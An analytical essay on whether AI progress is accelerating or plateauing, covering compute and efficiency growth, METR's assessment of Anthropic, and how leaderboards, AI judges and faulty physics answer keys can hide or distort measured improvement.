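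How long developers can pay depends partly on revenue, whose growth has accelerated. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of that acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because its revenue was growing tenfold a year while OpenAI's was growing three- to fourfold.

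The growth account treats efficiency as independent of compute, which probably makes a compute slowdown look too mild. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Some improvements may also pay off only in large training runs. Ho and colleagues assumed that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, because they had too little data to test the alternative. To see what difference it makes, suppose an old method gains 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, a new one gains 10, and the two are equally good at 10²¹ operations:

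| Training compute (operations) | New method's lead | Extra compute the old method would need |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0 points | None |
| 10²³ | 2 points | 1.7 times as much |
| 10²⁵ | 4 points | 2.8 times as much |
| 10²⁷ | 6 points | 4.6 times as much |

The algorithm is the same in every row, but its measured efficiency gain grows as developers scale up. If they stopped scaling up, that part of efficiency growth would stop too. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks algorithmic progress might be much slower without larger training runs.

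The two assumptions lead to very different forecasts for METR's time horizon. The table starts from a doubling time of 131 days and the same fivefold and sixfold growth rates, and treats the logarithm of the horizon as proportional to the logarithm of effective compute.

| Growth in training compute | Doubling time if efficiency is independent of compute | Doubling time if efficiency growth is proportional to compute growth |
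|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 131 days | 131 days |
| 2.2 times a year | 172 days | 262 days |
| None | 249 days | No growth |

Between 2019 and 2025, training compute and time horizons both grew roughly three- to fourfold a year. This is what we would expect from the right-hand column if the two are closely tied, but two steady trends can also match by coincidence. A real slowdown in compute would test that link better than any reanalysis of the period when both were growing steadily.

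### Reinforcement learning as a temporary boost

Some inputs can grow quickly only while they are small. Many people attribute the faster pace since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which at first used a tiny share of training compute. Developers could therefore greatly increase the compute they used for it without spending much more in total. Ord estimated in October 2025 that they had scaled up this compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. Another increase of that size would multiply the whole cost by about a million.

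An invented example shows when the boost ends. Total training compute grows fivefold every year, and reinforcement learning starts with 0.1% of it:

| Year | Total compute | Share for reinforcement learning | Yearly growth in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | |
| 1 | 5 | 1% | 50 times |
| 2 | 25 | 10% | 50 times |
| 3 | 125 | 50% | 25 times |
| 4 | 625 | 50% | 5 times |

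Reinforcement learning's growth falls from 1.7 powers of ten a year to 0.7, although the total budget grows as fast as ever and each tenfold increase achieves as much as before. An analyst who knew only the total budget would have recorded the early gains as efficiency, and would then see efficiency growth drop for no apparent reason. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7, time horizons are about 11 times as long as they would otherwise have been, and they keep that lead when doubling slows to every 7 months again.

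Epoch AI found a one-off jump with reasoning models, which is what a sudden reallocation of compute should produce. The steady pace on WeirdML would also fit this account. But Epoch AI noted that in the same few months, models also began writing out their reasoning and using more compute to answer each question. If the speed-up began in April 2024, before the first reasoning models, reinforcement learning may not explain the whole change.

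People who doubt that the pace must slow can reply that a fixed share of compute limits the amount of reinforcement learning but not its quality. Developers can find better training tasks and waste less compute on them, and they may find another small input to scale up. The same reply applies to Ge and colleagues' forecast that gains from reasoning would slow.

So far the results favour the reply. OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning first, so its models should have been the first to slow down. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, OpenAI's best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 16.5 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. Extending the second period to July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did not beat GPT-5.5 Pro, lowers the second rate to 12.7 points a year. That is a slight slowdown at most, and GPT-6 Astra has since raised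 OpenAI's best score again. Across all developers, the ECI record and METR's November figures show no slowdown either.

A boost to progress could still be fading while something new speeds progress up and hides the effect. The most likely source of such a speedup is AI's contribution to AI research, and the most detailed evidence on that comes from Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to assess whether progress there had accelerated and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free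 use of Anthropic's models. Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of ECI:

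| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggests two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and the link between scores on well-specified tasks and broader usefulness is uncertain.

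Scores from public models are also consistent with a smaller acceleration. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's best public score rose by 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the second period ends twelve days earlier, with Claude Opus 4.8, the rate is only 16 points a year. Most of the apparent acceleration therefore comes from one large step to a new class of model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could support that reading but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out. Including those models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

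Progress can jump once and then also continue at a faster rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the data quite well. If that reading is right, the jump was a one-off, and only the steeper trend would be useful for predicting next year's pace.

### Attributing the change to AI

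METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this implies a pace 1.7 times the historical one from AI alone, since 80% of the 0.9 increase over the historical pace is about 0.7. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

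If total growth was 1.48 powers of ten a year, with 0.70 from compute and 0.78 from efficiency, a pace 1.9 times as fast requires 2.81. Compute still contributes 0.70, so efficiency has to contribute 2.11, which is 2.7 times its earlier rate.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar calculation. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Researchers need both labour and compute for experiments to find better algorithms. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so making progress two to three times as fast through labour alone takes four to nine times as much labour. Because the easiest ideas are also gone after several months at the faster pace, Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that it takes about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally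 report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models.

These figures assume that compute for experiments grew no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts this, because a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has good reason to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli uses this formula:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

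If only labour increases, it must grow sixfold to make progress 2.7 times as fast. If experiment compute also triples relative to its old trend, that makes progress 1.6 times as fast, and labour needs to grow only 2.4-fold to reach the same total speed-up. AI's share of the speed-up, measured in logarithms, then drops from all of it to half. Tadepalli estimates that share at below 50%.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, since a company can run more experiments without making its main training runs grow faster. Davidson believes only labour accelerated, not compute. If Tadepalli is right, how much credit AI should get also becomes partly a matter of definition, because Anthropic would have bought the extra compute in response to AI's help.

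In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues instead that the industry's speed-up in 2024 was OpenAI's alone, and that Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning may have doubled each company's pace once, a year later at Anthropic than at OpenAI. If so, AI research assistants explain little of the speed-up, and Anthropic's boost could run out in the way described above.

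The timing only partly fits nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, but its best score on Epoch AI's index rose at only about 9 points a year over the next seven months. The explanation therefore requires Anthropic to have scaled up reinforcement learning well after that release. METR saw Anthropic's internal figures on reinforcement learning, including the compute used, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. But METR also thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, so a delayed boost from reinforcement learning could have contributed at the start of the acceleration.

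Outsiders can't check which explanation is right. Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so the public version lacks the numbers needed to separate input growth from returns. Even people who saw the evidence found much of it open to several interpretations. The 80% figure is a judgement that readers have to take on trust, although the 1.9-fold estimate has a published confidence interval.

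The cause of the faster pace affects how long it can last. Cotra argues that when the pace of progress doubles, researchers use up easy ideas twice as fast, while the number of human researchers grows no faster than before. AI's contribution then has to keep increasing to hold the new pace. If that contribution levelled off at ten times, progress would gradually slow again, even if training compute kept growing as usual and each tenfold increase in effective compute still added as many points. In the growth account, this would appear as a fall in *a*, the yearly gain in efficiency.

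## When users and raters cannot see an improvement

Most people judge AI progress without benchmarks, by using a new model for a few days and deciding whether it seems better than the last one. Preference leaderboards collect similar judgements in bulk by showing people two models' answers to the same request and asking which is better. Both methods can suggest a plateau while models are still improving. Piper (2025), in *It's getting harder to measure just how good AI is getting*, argued that progress had become harder for casual observers to see but had not slowed.

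People can miss an improvement for three reasons. Their requests may be so easy that the older model already handled them well. They may be unable to tell which of two answers is correct. Or they may prefer the weaker model's style.

### How votes become ratings

The best-known preference leaderboard is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Its operators found that Elo ratings, which change after every vote, depended too much on the order of the votes. They switched to the Bradley-Terry model, according to *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026). This finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes together. If one model leads another by d points, its chance of winning a vote is:

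win chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Suppose voters can see the stronger model's advantage on 20% of prompts and choose at random on the rest. The stronger model wins all of the 20% and half of the other 80%, or 60% in total, which gives it a lead of about 70 points. The lead shrinks quickly as the visible share falls:

| Prompts on which the advantage is visible | Win chance | Lead | Votes needed to detect it with 80% power |
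|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 70 points | 190 |
| 10% | 55% | 35 points | 780 |
| 5% | 52.5% | 17 points | 3,100 |

If three successive models each improved by the same amount, but users' requests stayed the same, the gains on the leaderboard could be 70, 35 and then 17 points. The chart would show a slowdown because the older models could already handle most of what people ask. The same effect may explain part of GPT-5's poor reception.

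Arena's real ratings have not flattened in this way. The AI Index reported that the leading score rose 98 points between February 2025 and March 2026, which means the later leader would win about 64% of votes against the earlier one. But by March 2026, at most 25 points separated the top four companies, and a 25-point lead wins only 54% of votes. A user who switched between those companies' models would have trouble noticing any difference.

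Ranking models on hard prompts alone can reveal a gain that the overall ranking hides. Suppose that only 10% of prompts are hard, and that voters can see the new model's advantage on half of the hard prompts and none of the rest. The new model leads by 17 points overall, but on the hard prompts it wins 75% of votes and leads by 191 points. The analyst has to decide what counts as hard before seeing the votes, because selecting the prompts that the new model happened to win would produce a large lead even if the two models were equally good.

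### When style decides the vote

Style can hide a real improvement or create the appearance of one. Suppose again that the new model's advantage is visible on 20% of prompts, and that it wins all of those. On the rest, voters go by tone and layout and choose the older model 65% of the time. The new model then wins only 48% of votes and ranks 14 points below the older model, despite being more capable. If the new model were no more capable but voters preferred its style on 60% of all prompts, it would rank 70 points above the older model.

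Developers can also influence the ratings directly. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a study by Singh and colleagues, which found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and published only the best result. If a company tests ten equally good versions and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. Ratings would rise while this practice spread and stop rising once every company had adopted it, which could create a false acceleration and then a false slowdown.

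Singh and colleagues also found that companies with closed models got more data from Arena, which made their models better suited to Arena's voters rather than better in general. *Why machines will still not rule the world* concludes that these leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical requests. That may be too harsh when users can check the results themselves, but it is a fair warning about expert questions.

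Replacing the voters with an AI judge is quicker but raises the same problem. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* reports rankings in which an AI judge compared each model's answers with those of one fixed model. With OpenAI's o1 as the fixed model, the correlation with Arena's ranking (Kendall's tau) was 0.48, so the judge and the voters put about 74% of pairs of models in the same order. We can't tell from the correlation which of them was right about the other 26%.

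### When the judge cannot check the answer

Voters' ability to recognise a correct answer limits how much progress a leaderboard can show. Say the new model answers a share a of questions correctly and the old one a share b. When exactly one answer is right, voters pick it with probability q, and otherwise they choose at random. The new model's win chance is then:

win chance = 1/2 + (q − 1/2)(a − b)

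Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 90%:

| How often voters pick the right answer | New model's win chance | New model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65% | 108 points |
| 75% | 57.5% | 53 points |
| 60% | 53% | 21 points |
| 50% | 50% | None |
| 40% | 47% | −21 points |

In the last row, voters find the wrong answers more convincing than the right ones, so the better model loses. Harder questions tend to lower q, so using them helps only if voters can still judge the answers.

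Even specialists may need a long time to judge answers to advanced questions. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) notes that experts often have to work through a long solution themselves before they can find the error in it. A voter who spends a couple of minutes reading two such solutions is probably close to guessing.

Voters judge answers better if they can test them. *BigCodeArena* (2025) had people compare programs that they could run. It kept only conversations with at least two turns in which the code had run, which left 4,731 votes from about 14,000 conversations. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and o1-mini, formed a clear top group, and the rankings were consistent when the paper compared models within the same programming language or environment. The filter discarded two thirds of the conversations, but the remaining votes are better evidence of whether the code works.

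### When the answer key is wrong

Experts who write a problem's answer in advance can also fail to recognise a better one. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*. Most extended known methods to a new case, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers replaced algebraic answers with hard-to-guess numbers so that a program could mark them.

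GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web and run code, at an average cost of $2.33 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, and two models with downloadable weights 27 and 21. The researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. They then checked with the experts and found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution.

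Without that second look, the test would have understated Astra's score and possibly its lead. If the answer key had stayed wrong on four problems that Astra solved, including the three that Opus missed, Astra would have lost four points and Opus one, leaving both at 45. As a model improves, errors in the key make up a larger share of its apparent errors.

Each model took the full test only once, so Astra's lead over Opus is uncertain. Both solved 46 problems without web access. Some experts had used AI tools on their problems, so the answers may have leaked.

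The same fault affects well-known physics benchmarks. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of six of them by specialists. For the three that drew on public exercises, the reviewers examined 152 answers marked wrong and found the model at fault in only four. On one problem about the tension in a rope, the automatic marker gave GPT-5.6 Sol no credit for answering P/(3√6), although the answer in the key, √6P/18, is the same quantity.

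The corrections changed the apparent progress between models as well as their scores. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol was out by July:

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro, before and after correction | GPT-5.6 Sol, before and after correction | GPT-5.6 Sol's lead, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 46.5%, 89.9% | 26.5%, 90.2% | −20 points, 0 |
| HLE-Physics | 41.0%, 64.9% | 47.3%, 78.7% | 6 points, 14 |
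| CMT-Benchmark | 50.5%, 78.1% | 61.0%, 87.2% | 11 points, 9 |
| CritPt | 17.7%, 54.6% | 32.3%, 87.5% | 15 points, 33 |

In the original PHYBench scores, the newer model did much worse than the older one. On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, the newer model scored higher, but its original lead was less than half of its corrected lead. A marker that rejects two thirds of all correct answers shrinks every score, and every gap between scores, by two thirds. CritPt's original figures roughly fit this pattern.

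The corrected figures cover fewer questions than the original ones, because Ansari and colleagues dropped those they could not repair and had time to review only 56 of the 70 on CritPt. On PHYBench and HLE-Physics, they reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so removing the faulty ones probably raised its score more than Gemini's. Most of the CritPt increase does seem to come from better marking, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed problems before anyone changed their wording.

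### The case that users are right

Users may be unimpressed because they can't see the progress, but also because models have improved less at their work than at benchmark tasks. Developers can most easily train models on tasks that a program can score, and Naam argues that benchmarks favour the same clear-cut tasks over messy real work. Users' impressions are vague, but they may cover a more representative sample of work than benchmarks do, because users ask for help with whatever they need to get done.

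Rapid progress on checkable work can also make little difference to a whole job. Suppose a researcher spends half of a project on calculations that a program can check and half on choosing questions and interpreting results. If AI makes the calculations ten times as fast, the project takes 55% as long as before. A second tenfold improvement cuts that only to 50.5%. Benchmarks would show two equal advances, but the researcher would hardly notice the second.

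On judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update, models failed to design any AI evaluations that METR's staff found useful and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. The failed designs are hard to blame on judges who couldn't recognise good work, because METR's staff were the intended users. The result on philosophical arguments is more open to doubt, because its meaning depends on whose verdict counts as correct.

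Neither result shows how fast models' judgement is improving. METR judged the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The quality of the designs rose while the number of useful ones stayed at zero, so counting only useful designs would have hidden the progress until a model produced the first one.

The update does not show whether judgement is improving nearly as fast as coding or much more slowly. Faisal reports that METR had only a few judgement tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

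Researchers who use AI describe a similar weakness. Chandra and colleagues found that AI agents were poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original proved too hard. When asked for new problems, the agents concentrated on details that a physicist might find dull. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is one reason agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, but acknowledge that they can't quantify these impressions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that people at the company still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

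Automatic checking of the work makes fast progress easier but doesn't guarantee it, so it doesn't explain all of the unevenness. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's later figures for its own agents. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model, even though engineers can test such code by running it. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML, although a program scores that benchmark too.

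The users' strongest case is therefore that progress has been uneven, and slow in the work many people do. If the pace of improvement in that work had fallen, this would be a plateau for those people, but not for AI generally while coding and mathematics kept advancing.

### Telling hidden progress from missing progress

If experts can recognise better answers and still see no improvement, there probably isn't one. Blind comparisons can test this if they also measure how well the experts judge. *SlopBench* (2026), which compares how repetitive and formulaic models' writing is, shows the basic method. Its website hides the models' names, places their texts on random sides, and sets a minimum reading time. But each model had only 142 to 181 comparisons, too few to detect even a 60% win rate reliably. Many older votes also lack a record of the exact texts, so nobody can check what the voters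 overlooked.

For expert questions, the organisers should mix in pairs in which they know that exactly one answer is right. Those pairs give an estimate of q, and the earlier formula then converts the win rate into a gain in accuracy:

a − b = (win chance − 1/2) / (q − 1/2)

Suppose a new model wins 53% of the comparisons. If the experts choose correctly on 60% of the known pairs, the model's accuracy has risen by 30 percentage points, and most of the gain did not show in the votes. If they choose correctly on 90%, accuracy has risen by only 7.5 points, and the small lead reflects a small improvement. The method works only if the known pairs are about as hard to judge as the others. It also becomes very imprecise when the experts are right only slightly more than half the time. For example, if their true rate were 55% instead of 60%, the estimated gain would double.

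A model's judgement often can't be checked against a known answer, but some decisions eventually have a clear outcome. A laboratory could ask an old and a new model which of two proposed experiments is more likely to work, and then run both. The scores would not depend on how persuasively each model explained its choice. If the old model chooses correctly 60% of the time and the new one 70%, the laboratory would need about 350 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test is slow because both models have to answer before the experiments end, since a model trained later might have read the results.

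The third test is to get harder requests from the same users. People tend to give a better model more difficult work, and this can hide progress in their records. OpenAI's September report describes agents handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. In this invented company, the success rate stays flat instead:

| | Easy tasks | Success on easy tasks | Hard tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success |
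|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80% | 90% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| Second year | 50% | 95% | 50% | 55% | 75% |

The model improved on both kinds of task, and its success rate on hard ones nearly tripled. The company's overall rate still fell slightly because half of its requests were now hard. A similar shift toward harder requests could explain some of the gap that Naam finds between benchmarks and real work. Faisal reports that in real work, the horizons at an 80% success rate were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The shift could explain all of the gap's growth only if the work that staff assign has become much harder.

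To remove the effect, the company would give both models the same new tasks, including work its staff had considered too difficult for the old one. If the new model does no better on those tasks, and experts who have proved they can judge the answers agree, the staff are right that progress in their work has stalled. The old model also needs to retry any tasks it has already failed, since it might succeed the second time by luck.
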